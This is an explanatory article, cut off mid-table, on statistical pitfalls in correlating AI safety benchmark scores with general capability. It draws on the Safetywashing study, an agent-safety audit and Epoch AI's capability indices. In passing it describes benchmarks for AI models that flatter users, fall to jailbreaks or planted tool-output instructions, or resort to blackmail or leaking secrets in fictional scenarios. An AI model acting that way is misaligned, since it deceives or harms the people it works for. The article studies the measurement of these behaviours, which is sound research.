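# Statistical pitfalls in estimating how much model capability explains benchmark scores

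## How a capability score is built and correlated with another benchmark

Researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Capability benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or skill. Safety benchmarks test for behavior such as repeating falsehoods, flattering the user or helping with a crime. More capable models often score better on safety benchmarks too, which makes it hard to know whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability.

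One way to estimate how much capability explains a benchmark's scores is to take a set of models (the model panel) and combine each model's results on several capability benchmarks into one number, its capability score. The correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on the benchmark under examination, the target benchmark, is called the capability correlation. A value near +1 means that more capable models almost always score higher on the target, while a value near 0 means that knowing a model's capability hardly helps to predict its rank. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this method to dozens of safety benchmarks, and later work has followed their approach.

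### From a table of results to one number per model

A capability score is calculated from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. In this invented example, five models are scored on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, plus a safety test on which a higher score means safer behaviour. Standardised scores are in brackets, and rank 1 is the lowest.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety test | Safety rank |
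|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (−1.41) | 35 (−1.41) | 10 (−1.41) | −2.44 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| B | 50 (−0.71) | 55 (0.00) | 20 (−0.71) | −0.81 | 2 | 61 | 4 |
| C | 60 (0.00) | 45 (−0.71) | 40 (0.71) | −0.05 | 3 | 58 | 3 |
| D | 70 (0.71) | 65 (0.71) | 50 (1.41) | 1.59 | 4 | 55 | 2 |
| E | 80 (1.41) | 75 (1.41) | 30 (0.00) | 1.71 | 5 | 80 | 5 |

A ten-point gap can be large on one test and trivial on another, so we first put the columns on a common scale. We subtract the column's mean from each score, then divide by the column's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean). The knowledge column has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so Model E's score of 80 becomes (80 − 60) / 14.1 ≈ 1.41. Every column now has mean 0 and variance 1.

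The next step combines the three columns into one score. A plain average would do, but Ren and colleagues use the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised columns that varies most across models (among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1). In the example, knowledge correlates at 0.9 with reasoning and at 0.7 with maths, while reasoning and maths correlate at 0.5. If C is the matrix of these correlations, with ones on the diagonal, the weights are the entries of the vector v that solves Cv = λv for the largest possible λ. Here λ is 2.41 and the weights are 0.63 for knowledge, 0.58 for reasoning and 0.52 for maths. Knowledge gets the most weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two tests. Dividing λ by the number of tests gives the share of the variation in the table that this component captures, which is 2.41 / 3 = 0.80.

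Each model's capability score is then its weighted sum. For model D, that is 0.63 × 0.71 + 0.58 × 0.71 + 0.52 × 1.41 = 1.59. The score has no natural unit. Zero is the average of these five models, and a score of 1.59 in this panel does not correspond to any fixed score in another panel.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues explain that they fill the matrix C with rank correlations because ordinary correlations are sensitive to outliers. The method therefore derives the weights from ranks but applies them to the standardised scores. In the invented table, the scores in each column are evenly spaced, so both kinds of correlation give the same matrix.

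The last step is to correlate the models' capability scores with their scores on the target benchmark. Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the models' ranks on the two lists. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models A, C and E have the same rank on both lists. B is second in capability and fourth in safety, and D is the reverse, so Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

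With ranks, one extreme score cannot dominate the correlation, and the relation need not be a straight line. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. Model E leads the safety test by 19 points, and ρ would be the same if it led by one. Even a target benchmark on which all models score between 60 and 62 can yield a ρ of 1. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how steeply target scores rise with capability scores, and they consider a benchmark prone to misuse when both the correlation and the slope are high.

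### What the number describes and why people want it

A capability correlation describes a panel of models rather than any single model, so it can change when the panel does. If model A is removed from the invented table and every step is redone, the other four models keep the same scores and the same capability order, but ρ drops from 0.60 to 0.20, because much of the agreement came from A ranking last on both lists. The result also depends on how capability is calculated. With all five models, replacing the principal component with a plain average makes D and E tie on capability and lowers ρ to 0.46. A panel of five exaggerates these changes, but they also occur on a smaller scale in real panels.

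The demand for capability correlations comes from a worry that developers can advertise general capability gains as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Training a bigger model on more data will raise its score on any benchmark that tracks capability. One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. It has an ambiguous part and a disambiguated part, which its creators added for contrast and which works like an ordinary question-answering test. In Ren and colleagues' data, the disambiguated part has a capability correlation of 76.8%. They complain that Google DeepMind, among others, has nonetheless reported it as a safety metric.

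The number can also help safety researchers decide what to work on. If a safety problem shrinks as models get more capable, they can leave it to ordinary AI development and work on problems that persist. This is the main argument of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the research team's own summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The summary limits the claim to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, and excludes diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has crossed some threshold of capability.

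### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues built the capability score from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and several tests of common-sense reasoning. They ran separate analyses of 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The main results come from the chat models. For these models, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in capability results, and capability scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 chat model.

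Before computing correlations, the team rescored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, for instance by replacing the attack success rate with the attack failure rate. A negative capability correlation therefore means that the more capable models in the panel tended to do worse on safety. The team reports correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822, not a proportion.

| Target benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation, chat models |
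|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | group differences in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| GCG jailbreaks | resisting automatically generated attack strings | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts meant to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
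| TAP jailbreaks | resisting attack prompts that another model writes | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88.6% |

The study gives two comparisons for judging the size of these correlations. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average across the chat models. A safety benchmark that correlates at 80% with the capability score is therefore about as close to it as the two maths sections are to each other. Correlations under 40% count as low.

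That cut-off is a convention, and it takes the sign into account, so sycophancy, at −66.8%, falls under 40% and is labelled "low" alongside benchmarks near zero. The label makes sense for judging whether a developer could raise the score just by making the model more capable. It is much less suitable for judging how far capability accounts for the ranking, since capability predicts these chat models' order on sycophancy (in reverse) slightly better than their order on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of user votes, which the study counts as highly correlated at 62.1%. Only the size of the correlation matters for that second purpose. The study's conclusion does list sycophancy and weapons knowledge separately, as significantly negative.

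As a second check, the team correlated the target benchmarks with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. For 21 of the 26 chat models, they had published figures or could estimate compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). The results mostly agree with the capability correlations, with correlations of 81.6% for ETHICS, 83.1% for TruthfulQA MC1 and −66.8% for sycophancy. The correlations for the jailbreak tests are closer to zero, with GCG at −9.2%. Using compute avoids having to choose which tests define capability, but in this study compute correlates so strongly with the capability score (96.5% for base models) that the agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

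The most instructive case concerns calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Here the team correlated each metric with plain accuracy on the same questions, instead of with the capability score. For chat models answering MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability forecasts, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. Another metric, root mean squared calibration error, came to 20.1%. The algebra accounts for the difference. Write p(c) for the share of correct answers among those that a model gives with confidence c. The Brier score then splits into two averages:

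Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The first term is calibration error. The second term falls towards zero as the model's answers become nearly all correct, so an accurate model gets a good Brier score partly because it is accurate. How strongly calibration correlates with capability therefore depends on the formula used to measure it. A researcher who finds a high correlation may be able to fix the metric instead of abandoning the topic.

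Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capability. They add that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which ones. For example, ANLI and the jailbreak tests are both called tests of adversarial robustness, but ANLI, a reading-inference test made of items that fooled earlier models, has a capability correlation of 81.5%. They recommend that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark report its capability correlation, that designers look for safety properties that do not rise with capability, and that developers stop claiming safety gains unless safety has improved by more than capability alone would bring. They also recommend rechecking the correlations regularly, because new training techniques can change them.

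Ren and colleagues caution that a low capability correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that returned random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Most of the bias benchmarks had low correlations, and they say that this does not validate the datasets. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that a high correlation may mean either that the safety property improves with capability or that the benchmark fails to capture the property in cases where the two would differ. The summary also notes that correlations can change over time. TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models than it is now, and the team expected the same change for sycophancy.

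### Two versions of the same paper

In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues build the capability score from fourteen benchmarks, adding GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Wikitext (predicting encyclopedia text), and they use 22 chat models and 24 base models. In the arXiv version, GPQA is instead a target benchmark, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues class it there as really a test of capability, with a correlation of 77.7%. They also make a stronger claim in the NeurIPS abstract, where they describe variance on many safety benchmarks as "largely explained by the capabilities component". In the arXiv abstract, they say only that many safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities.

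Most of the correlations that appear in both versions are nearly the same. ETHICS is at 0.80 instead of 0.82 for chat models, and WMDP is at −0.86 instead of −0.89. But the ambiguous part of BBQ, for chat models, is at +0.29 in the NeurIPS version and −0.37 in the arXiv version. Both values are below the 40% threshold in absolute value, so the correlation is still labeled "low" even though its sign changes. The panel of models and the capability tests both changed between versions, and the scoring may have changed too, so the published figures are not enough to determine which change was responsible. The NeurIPS version acknowledges that the correlations depend on the models and on the benchmarks behind the capability score.

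### The agent-safety audit

Two years later the same question came up for AI agents, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser instead of only answering in text. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, start from a developer who compares candidate models on a single safety score, and ask whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another. They re-ran four of them with the official code:

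- R-Judge presents 571 records of past agent activity, and the model has to label each one safe or unsafe. The official score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. The audit also uses specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly passes.
- InjecAgent plants hostile instructions in the output of a tool. The score is the share of attacks that fail, counting only the cases in which the model produced valid output. The audit used 300 items.
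- AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks with several steps, 44 in the audit. Safety is one minus the share of each task's grading criteria that the agent fulfils, on average, so an agent that tries to do harm and bungles it also counts as safe.
- AgentDojo tests resistance to planted instructions inside a simulated workplace, and checks the outcome from the state of that environment. The audit used its 100 items set in a messaging application.

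The panel had 22 models from nine developers: six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. InjecAgent covers all 22 models, R-Judge 21, AgentHarm 19 and AgentDojo only 5, because some models could not run the tool-using tests or gave too many unreadable answers. Eighteen models have results on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

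Wang and colleagues calculate the capability score as the plain average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA. They ran both tests themselves under one protocol, with the same 500 MMLU questions for every model, instead of relying on developers' figures. Two tests of static knowledge cover a much narrower range of capability than twelve varied benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither test covers tool use or planning.

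Unlike the Safetywashing study, the audit also compares the safety scores with outside measures. One is task success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Another, which the audit calls misalignment, covers 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets; a higher score means that it did so less often. A third, jailbreak safety, uses 50 forbidden requests, each placed in three published templates for getting around refusals. Wang and colleagues then use a partial correlation to test whether a safety score still correlates with an outside measure after controlling for capability. They convert all the scores to ranks, remove from the safety and outside-measure ranks whatever the capability rank predicts, and correlate what remains.

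In a later stage they enlarged the panel to 41 models from twelve developers, but only for the tests of capability, misalignment and jailbreak safety. They planned each stage after seeing earlier results, ran each model once per benchmark, and describe all the analyses as exploratory. The audit is unusually useful for studying the method because it records what happened to the same estimate as models were added.

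Both studies required choices about which capability tests to trust and which models to include. Those choices also determined the number of models, how many shared a developer or training recipe, and how widely their scores varied. Any one of these factors can change the size of a capability correlation, and sometimes its sign, even when no model's behavior changes.

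## Which capability tests define the capability score

Researchers define a capability score by choosing a set of tests, without a theory of capability to guide the choice. "General capability" therefore means whatever those tests have in common, and a different set can change the same safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

### What the component's share of variance measures

Studies usually report how much of the variation in capability results the first component captures. This figure mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate with one another, so a high value is weak evidence that capability is one thing or that the score measures it well.

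Take b standardised tests and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive value, r. The tests are then interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√b. The variance of the weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix, divided by b. The matrix has b ones on its diagonal and b(b − 1) other entries, all equal to r, which gives

λ = (b + b(b − 1)r) / b = 1 + (b − 1)r

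Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the whole table has a variance of b, and the component's share is

share = (1 + (b − 1)r) / b

The twelve capability tests that Ren and colleagues used have an average correlation of 0.675 across their chat models. With b = 12 and r = 0.675, the formula gives 8.425 / 12, or about 70%. The study reports 70.8%.

Real correlations are never all equal, so the formula gives a minimum, because equal weights are always an option and the best weights capture at least as much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) has figures for checking this. Krakauer ran the analysis separately on models from four periods, each time with MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (short programming problems).

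| Models | Number of models | Tests | Average correlation | Share from formula | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 0.675 | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Krakauer, 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 4 | 0.72 | 79.0% | 79% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 0.73 | 79.8% | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 0.43 | 57.3% | 64% |

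The formula is within one percentage point of the reported share in every row except the last, where the correlations between tests presumably vary the most.

The share also depends on how many tests there are. With two completely unrelated tests, the first component still explains 50% of the variance, so a 50% share from two tests is no evidence of a common ability. It would be quite strong evidence from twelve tests, because the first component of twelve unrelated tests explains only about 8%.

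The calculation uses no safety scores, so the 70.8% doesn't measure how much of the variance in any safety benchmark the component explains. The same component has a high correlation with ETHICS scores and a low one with Discrim-Eval scores. In their introduction, Ren and colleagues describe the component as "explaining around 70% of model performance across benchmarks", which is right only if "benchmarks" means the twelve capability tests.

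### What near-duplicate tests do to the score

Suppose a researcher builds a capability score from three equally weighted tests, one each of knowledge, maths and tool use, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A safety benchmark correlates at 0.6 with the knowledge test and at 0.15 with each of the other two. The researcher then adds three more knowledge tests. All four knowledge tests correlate at 0.95 with one another, and the new ones have the same correlations as the original with the maths test, the tool-use test and the safety benchmark.

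| | Three tests | Six tests, four of them on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of variance | 67% | 75% |
| Score's correlation with each knowledge test | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Score's correlation with maths and with tool use | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Capability correlation of the safety benchmark | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The extra tests add almost no information, but they make the component weight knowledge more heavily. The safety benchmark's correlation with the capability score rises from below 40%, the cutoff Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation, to well above it, though no model has changed. The component also explains a larger share of the variance, so the narrower score looks better.

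A plain average of the six tests has the same problem as principal components and gives the safety benchmark a correlation of 0.53. Averaging the knowledge tests first and then combining the three subjects brings the correlation back to 0.37. This requires the researcher to judge which tests belong together, but so does keeping all six separate, which counts knowledge four times.

Something similar may affect the twelve tests in the Safetywashing study. Four of them (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and COPA) test common-sense reasoning, and each correlates with the chat models' capability score at between 84.9% and 88.9%. MATH, a set of competition problems, correlates at only 61.5%. Ren and colleagues note in their appendix that some of the tests form clusters and may measure identical capabilities, while MATH and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, are more distinct. The correlations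 also depend on which models are tested. Among base models, MATH correlates with the score at 84.4%, and LAMBADA is the outlier at 72.8%.

Some of the study's targets, including GPQA and QuALITY, correlate with the capability score more strongly than MATH does. QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, correlates with the chat score at 88.8%, about as high as the best of the twelve. A researcher therefore cannot use the correlations to decide which benchmarks are capability tests and which are targets.

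### How the choice changed results in the agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge with MMLU and GPQA separately, across 20 models. They scored R-Judge in several ways, including balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
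| F1 (official) | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Balanced accuracy on R-Judge appears to follow capability closely when capability is measured only with MMLU, but only moderately when it is measured only with GPQA, even though the models and their R-Judge answers are the same. Twenty models are too few to estimate the gap between the two correlations precisely, but it looks fairly steady within this panel. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation with MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82, and the correlation with GPQA stayed between 0.42 and 0.67.

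The audit averaged its two tests. Using their first principal component instead would have produced the same ranking, because it always weights two positively correlated tests equally. With so few tests, the score depends almost entirely on which tests are chosen rather than how they are combined.

Developers also choose their own prompts and settings when they report results, so two published MMLU scores may come from quite different versions of the test. In an exploratory component analysis of 18 models, Wang and colleagues found that MMLU's loading (its correlation with the first component) was 0.42 when they used developers' published scores and 0.74 when they ran the test uniformly themselves. Their plan required a loading of at least 0.6, so the published scores would have failed the check.

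That analysis covered five measures, three of them safety scores, so neither loading is MMLU's weight in a score built only from capability tests. But the jump suggests that inconsistent testing had hidden much of what MMLU shares with the other measures. Inconsistent scores also make later adjustment for capability less complete.

The two tests are written exams that leave out planning and tool use, and more precise measurement would not fix that. Their average correlates at +0.60 with success on the customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, so it is a useful but incomplete proxy for agent skill. This matters for AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A model could score well there because it uses tools poorly, and a low correlation with the two-test average would not rule that out. Adding a tool-use test is not straightforward either. Wang and colleagues piloted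 the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, and found that its scores rewarded strict syntax.

### One capability dimension or several

The choice of capability tests would matter little if they all measured the same thing. Researchers disagree about how close the tests come to doing so, partly because any table of scores has a largest principal component, even if the scores are random numbers. With a limited number of models, some tests will correlate by luck.

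Parallel analysis is the usual way to allow for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size, or shuffles each column of the real table so that the scores in a row no longer belong to one model. The analyst then runs the component analysis on each one and keeps a real component only if it is larger than its random counterpart. In the audit's analysis of 18 models and five measures, the largest λ in the shuffled tables had a median of 1.71, although unrelated measures would give 1 in an unlimited sample. The threshold was the 95th percentile, 2.18. The real table's largest λ was about 2.4 with ordinary correlations but about 2.0 with rank correlations. No component passed with rank correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim a common factor.

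*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same test to a much larger set of results. Epoch kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours in the data. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 among the twelve benchmarks that accounted for most of the total weight. The second component was borderline when compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise.

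Models that score high on the second component tend to be strong at agent tasks and weak at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so the component is called "Claudiness". Its borderline result deserves some extra doubt because scores filled in from similar models repeat patterns already in the table, while random data have no such patterns. But the component also matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, which would be unlikely if it were just noise.

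Epoch AI also considers why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers improve them all together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The difference matters a lot for interpreting safety benchmarks. If abilities rise together only because developers work on each of them, a safety score may rise alongside them because developers also work on safety, and it could stop rising if that work stopped.

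In a separate Epoch AI analysis, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, across 17 benchmarks with at least five models in common for every pair. The summary gives medians of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but the description of the method swaps those two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, so the contrast between categories is unreliable. If all 17 benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance, far above the half that Epoch AI found in its component analysis. The two analyses use different benchmarks and models, and including models released years apart raises correlations. The apparent strength of general capability therefore depends on which benchmarks and models are included, even within one organisation's data.

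Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recounts two earlier attempts to apply statistical methods from human intelligence testing to language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM, a broad evaluation suite, and described three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small sample. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a set of abilities taken from research on human cognition to data on 591 models from a public leaderboard. When that failed, they settled on a general factor that applied to every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specific knowledge.

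Kearns's own work compares such factor models with scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or training compute. Factor models explain test scores by hidden abilities plus measurement error, but leave out size. Kearns therefore suspects that the general factor largely reflects model size. Kearns uses results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The tasks correlate at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after Kearns removes what size predicts, so size accounts for only part of the agreement among tests.

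In an ordinary factor model of these scores, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explain. Kearns then builds a model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. This model has three large factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14%. It also uses transformed scores, which stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. When the thesis applies the transformation without a size term, the split is almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to account for most of the change, although Kearns presents the change as a benefit of separating size from ability. This means that the apparent number of large dimensions can depend on the scale on which a researcher records scores. The new model also predicted tasks left out of the fit with a lower average error than a method based on principal components,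 but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

Parallel analysis suggested five factors for these 19 tasks, compared with one or two for Epoch AI's data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors that pass depends on the sample of models as well as on the abilities involved. With more models, the eigenvalues (λ) of random components shrink towards 1, so smaller real components can pass.

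Krakauer also claims that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% as models trained for extended reasoning arrived, which would mean that models are becoming more specialised. This is plausible, but the 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm a second factor. Krakauer's data are more useful here for showing how widely the correlations between tests vary. BIG-Bench Hard correlates with MMLU at 0.96, while HumanEval correlates with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 0.04. A capability score that combined BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU would therefore be coherent, but one that combined HumanEval and MMLU-Pro would average two nearly unrelated things.

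These analyses all find substantial common variation across capability tests, but they differ on what the remaining variation consists of. The remaining dimensions matter most for a capability correlation when the target benchmark correlates with one of them. For example, a safety benchmark for agents might track the agent skills in Epoch AI's second component, which a single capability score would largely fail to capture.

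### What a ready-made index solves and leaves open

A researcher can use a capability score that someone else maintains instead of building one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about forty benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method addresses the problem that principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, while real tables are mostly empty. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so fewer than one in five model-benchmark pairs has a score.

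Ho and colleagues fit one equation to all the scores at once:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 73% when α_b(C_m − D_b) is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Least squares finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

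Models can be compared on the index even if they took different tests. If one model took benchmarks A and B, another took B and C, and enough other models overlap with them, the shared results put all three benchmarks on a common scale. The index also allows comparison over time, because new benchmarks can be added as models reach the ceiling of old ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather than taking its zero from one panel. Other values still shift slightly whenever new data arrive, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model, so a study that uses the index should record the version date.

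The equation gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues say that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. The equation works reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Several Gemini models from Google show the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things.

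These misses also mean that the choice of tests matters. Epoch AI requires at least four results for a general ECI. Any four informative benchmarks would be enough if ability had one dimension, but if it has several, a model tested mainly on coding and a model tested mainly on images get scores that look comparable but measure different skills. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score low despite great skill in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

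The index shares some of the audit's data problems. It relies partly on scores reported by developers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may have picked flattering ones. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards that publish results whatever the outcome. It also warns that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates a model's index. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. That would distort the capability ranking in a panel that mixes open and closed models, even before any safety benchmark is considered.

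### Checks on the choice of tests

The simplest check is to drop one capability test at a time, rebuild the score and recompute the correlation. In the invented three-test example, dropping the knowledge test lowers the safety benchmark's correlation from 0.37 to 0.17, while dropping either of the others raises it to 0.43, so the correlation depends mainly on the knowledge test.

This check fails when several tests are near-duplicates. In the six-test version, dropping any single test leaves the correlation between 0.53 and 0.58. If the dropped test is one of the four knowledge tests, the other three still measure much the same thing. Dropping all four lowers the correlation to 0.17. So researchers should also remove whole groups of similar tests, such as the four common-sense tests in the Safetywashing study, and use the correlations among tests to define the groups.

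A stronger check uses two capability scores built from different material, such as written exams for one and tasks with tools for the other, each measured under a single protocol. If the target correlates about equally with both scores, the choice of tests is probably not driving the result. If the correlations differ, that difference is itself a result, which an average would hide. The check is much weaker when the two scores share most of their tests or both mainly reflect model size. Training compute is a weak second measure for the same reason, since it was very strongly correlated with the base models' capability score in the Safetywashing study.

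Researchers should also exclude from the capability score any benchmark they are using the score to explain. If someone averages MMLU, GPQA and a safety benchmark, where MMLU and GPQA correlate at 0.7 and the safety benchmark is uncorrelated with both, the safety benchmark will still correlate at 0.48 with the average because it is included in it. This mistake is easy to make with ready-made indices. Epoch AI finds that the ECI correlates with its own input benchmarks at a median of 0.90, compared with 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a combined score averages out the quirks of individual tests, but some of it comes from each benchmark correlating with itself.

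Capability tests that closely resemble the target benchmark cause the same problem, but less visibly. WMDP, for example, tests hazardous knowledge and counts models that know less as safer. The Safetywashing study's capability score includes MMLU and MedQA, which also test factual knowledge, much of it scientific or medical. WMDP's capability correlation of −88.6% is therefore close to what one would expect from another knowledge test with its scores reversed. Recomputing the capability score without MMLU and MedQA would show how much of the correlation depends on that overlap.

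## Which models are in the sample

A capability correlation depends on which models are tested, even when the capability tests are fixed. Most model panels contain groups, such as models from different years, or models with and without safety training. A correlation across the whole panel, called a pooled correlation, combines the trend within groups with the trend between groups, and these two trends can have opposite signs.

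### How pooling combines two relations

The covariance of two scores is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the ordinary correlation. If x is the capability score and y the target score, the covariance across a panel of several groups splits exactly into two sums:

total covariance = Σ p_g c_g + Σ p_g (x̄_g − x̄)(ȳ_g − ȳ)

Here p_g is the share of the panel in group g, c_g is the covariance within that group, x̄_g and ȳ_g are its mean scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the mean scores of the whole panel. The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. The variance of each score splits in the same way.

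Suppose a panel contains two equally sized groups of models, and both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Capability and the target are uncorrelated within each group, but the second group's means are two standard deviations higher on both scores. The within-group covariance is 0, and the between-group covariance is 1 because each group's mean lies 1 away from the panel mean. Each score's variance is 1 within groups plus 1 between groups, or 2 in total, so the pooled correlation is 1 / 2 = 0.5. A researcher would report a moderate correlation with capability, although capability does not help predict how models rank within either group.

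Now suppose the correlation within each group is +0.6, and the second group is two standard deviations higher in capability but two lower on the target. The within-group covariance is 0.6, the between-group covariance is −1, and the pooled correlation is (0.6 − 1) / 2 = −0.2. The correlation is positive within each group but negative in the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The between-group covariance also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. For two groups, it is p(1 − p) times the product of the two gaps in means, where p is the second group's share of the panel. For given gaps, it is largest when the groups are the same size.

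| Second group's share of the panel | No correlation inside groups, second group higher on both scores | +0.6 inside groups, second group higher in capability and lower on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 25% | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| 10% | 0.26 | +0.18 |

In the last column, the sign depends on how many models of each kind the researcher happened to include.

The formula also works on ranks, as long as each model keeps its rank from the full panel. Computing a Spearman correlation within one group re-ranks that group's models, so published ρ values for groups do not combine exactly to give the pooled ρ.

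### Base models and chat models

Ren and colleagues give capability correlations for base models as well as chat models in their appendix, so readers can see how much the choice of group matters.

| Target benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −90.6% | −88.6% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions, such as a word limit) | 16.6% | 57.8% |
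| BBQ, ambiguous part | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE part (declining to help with cyberattacks) | −19.6% | 40.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |

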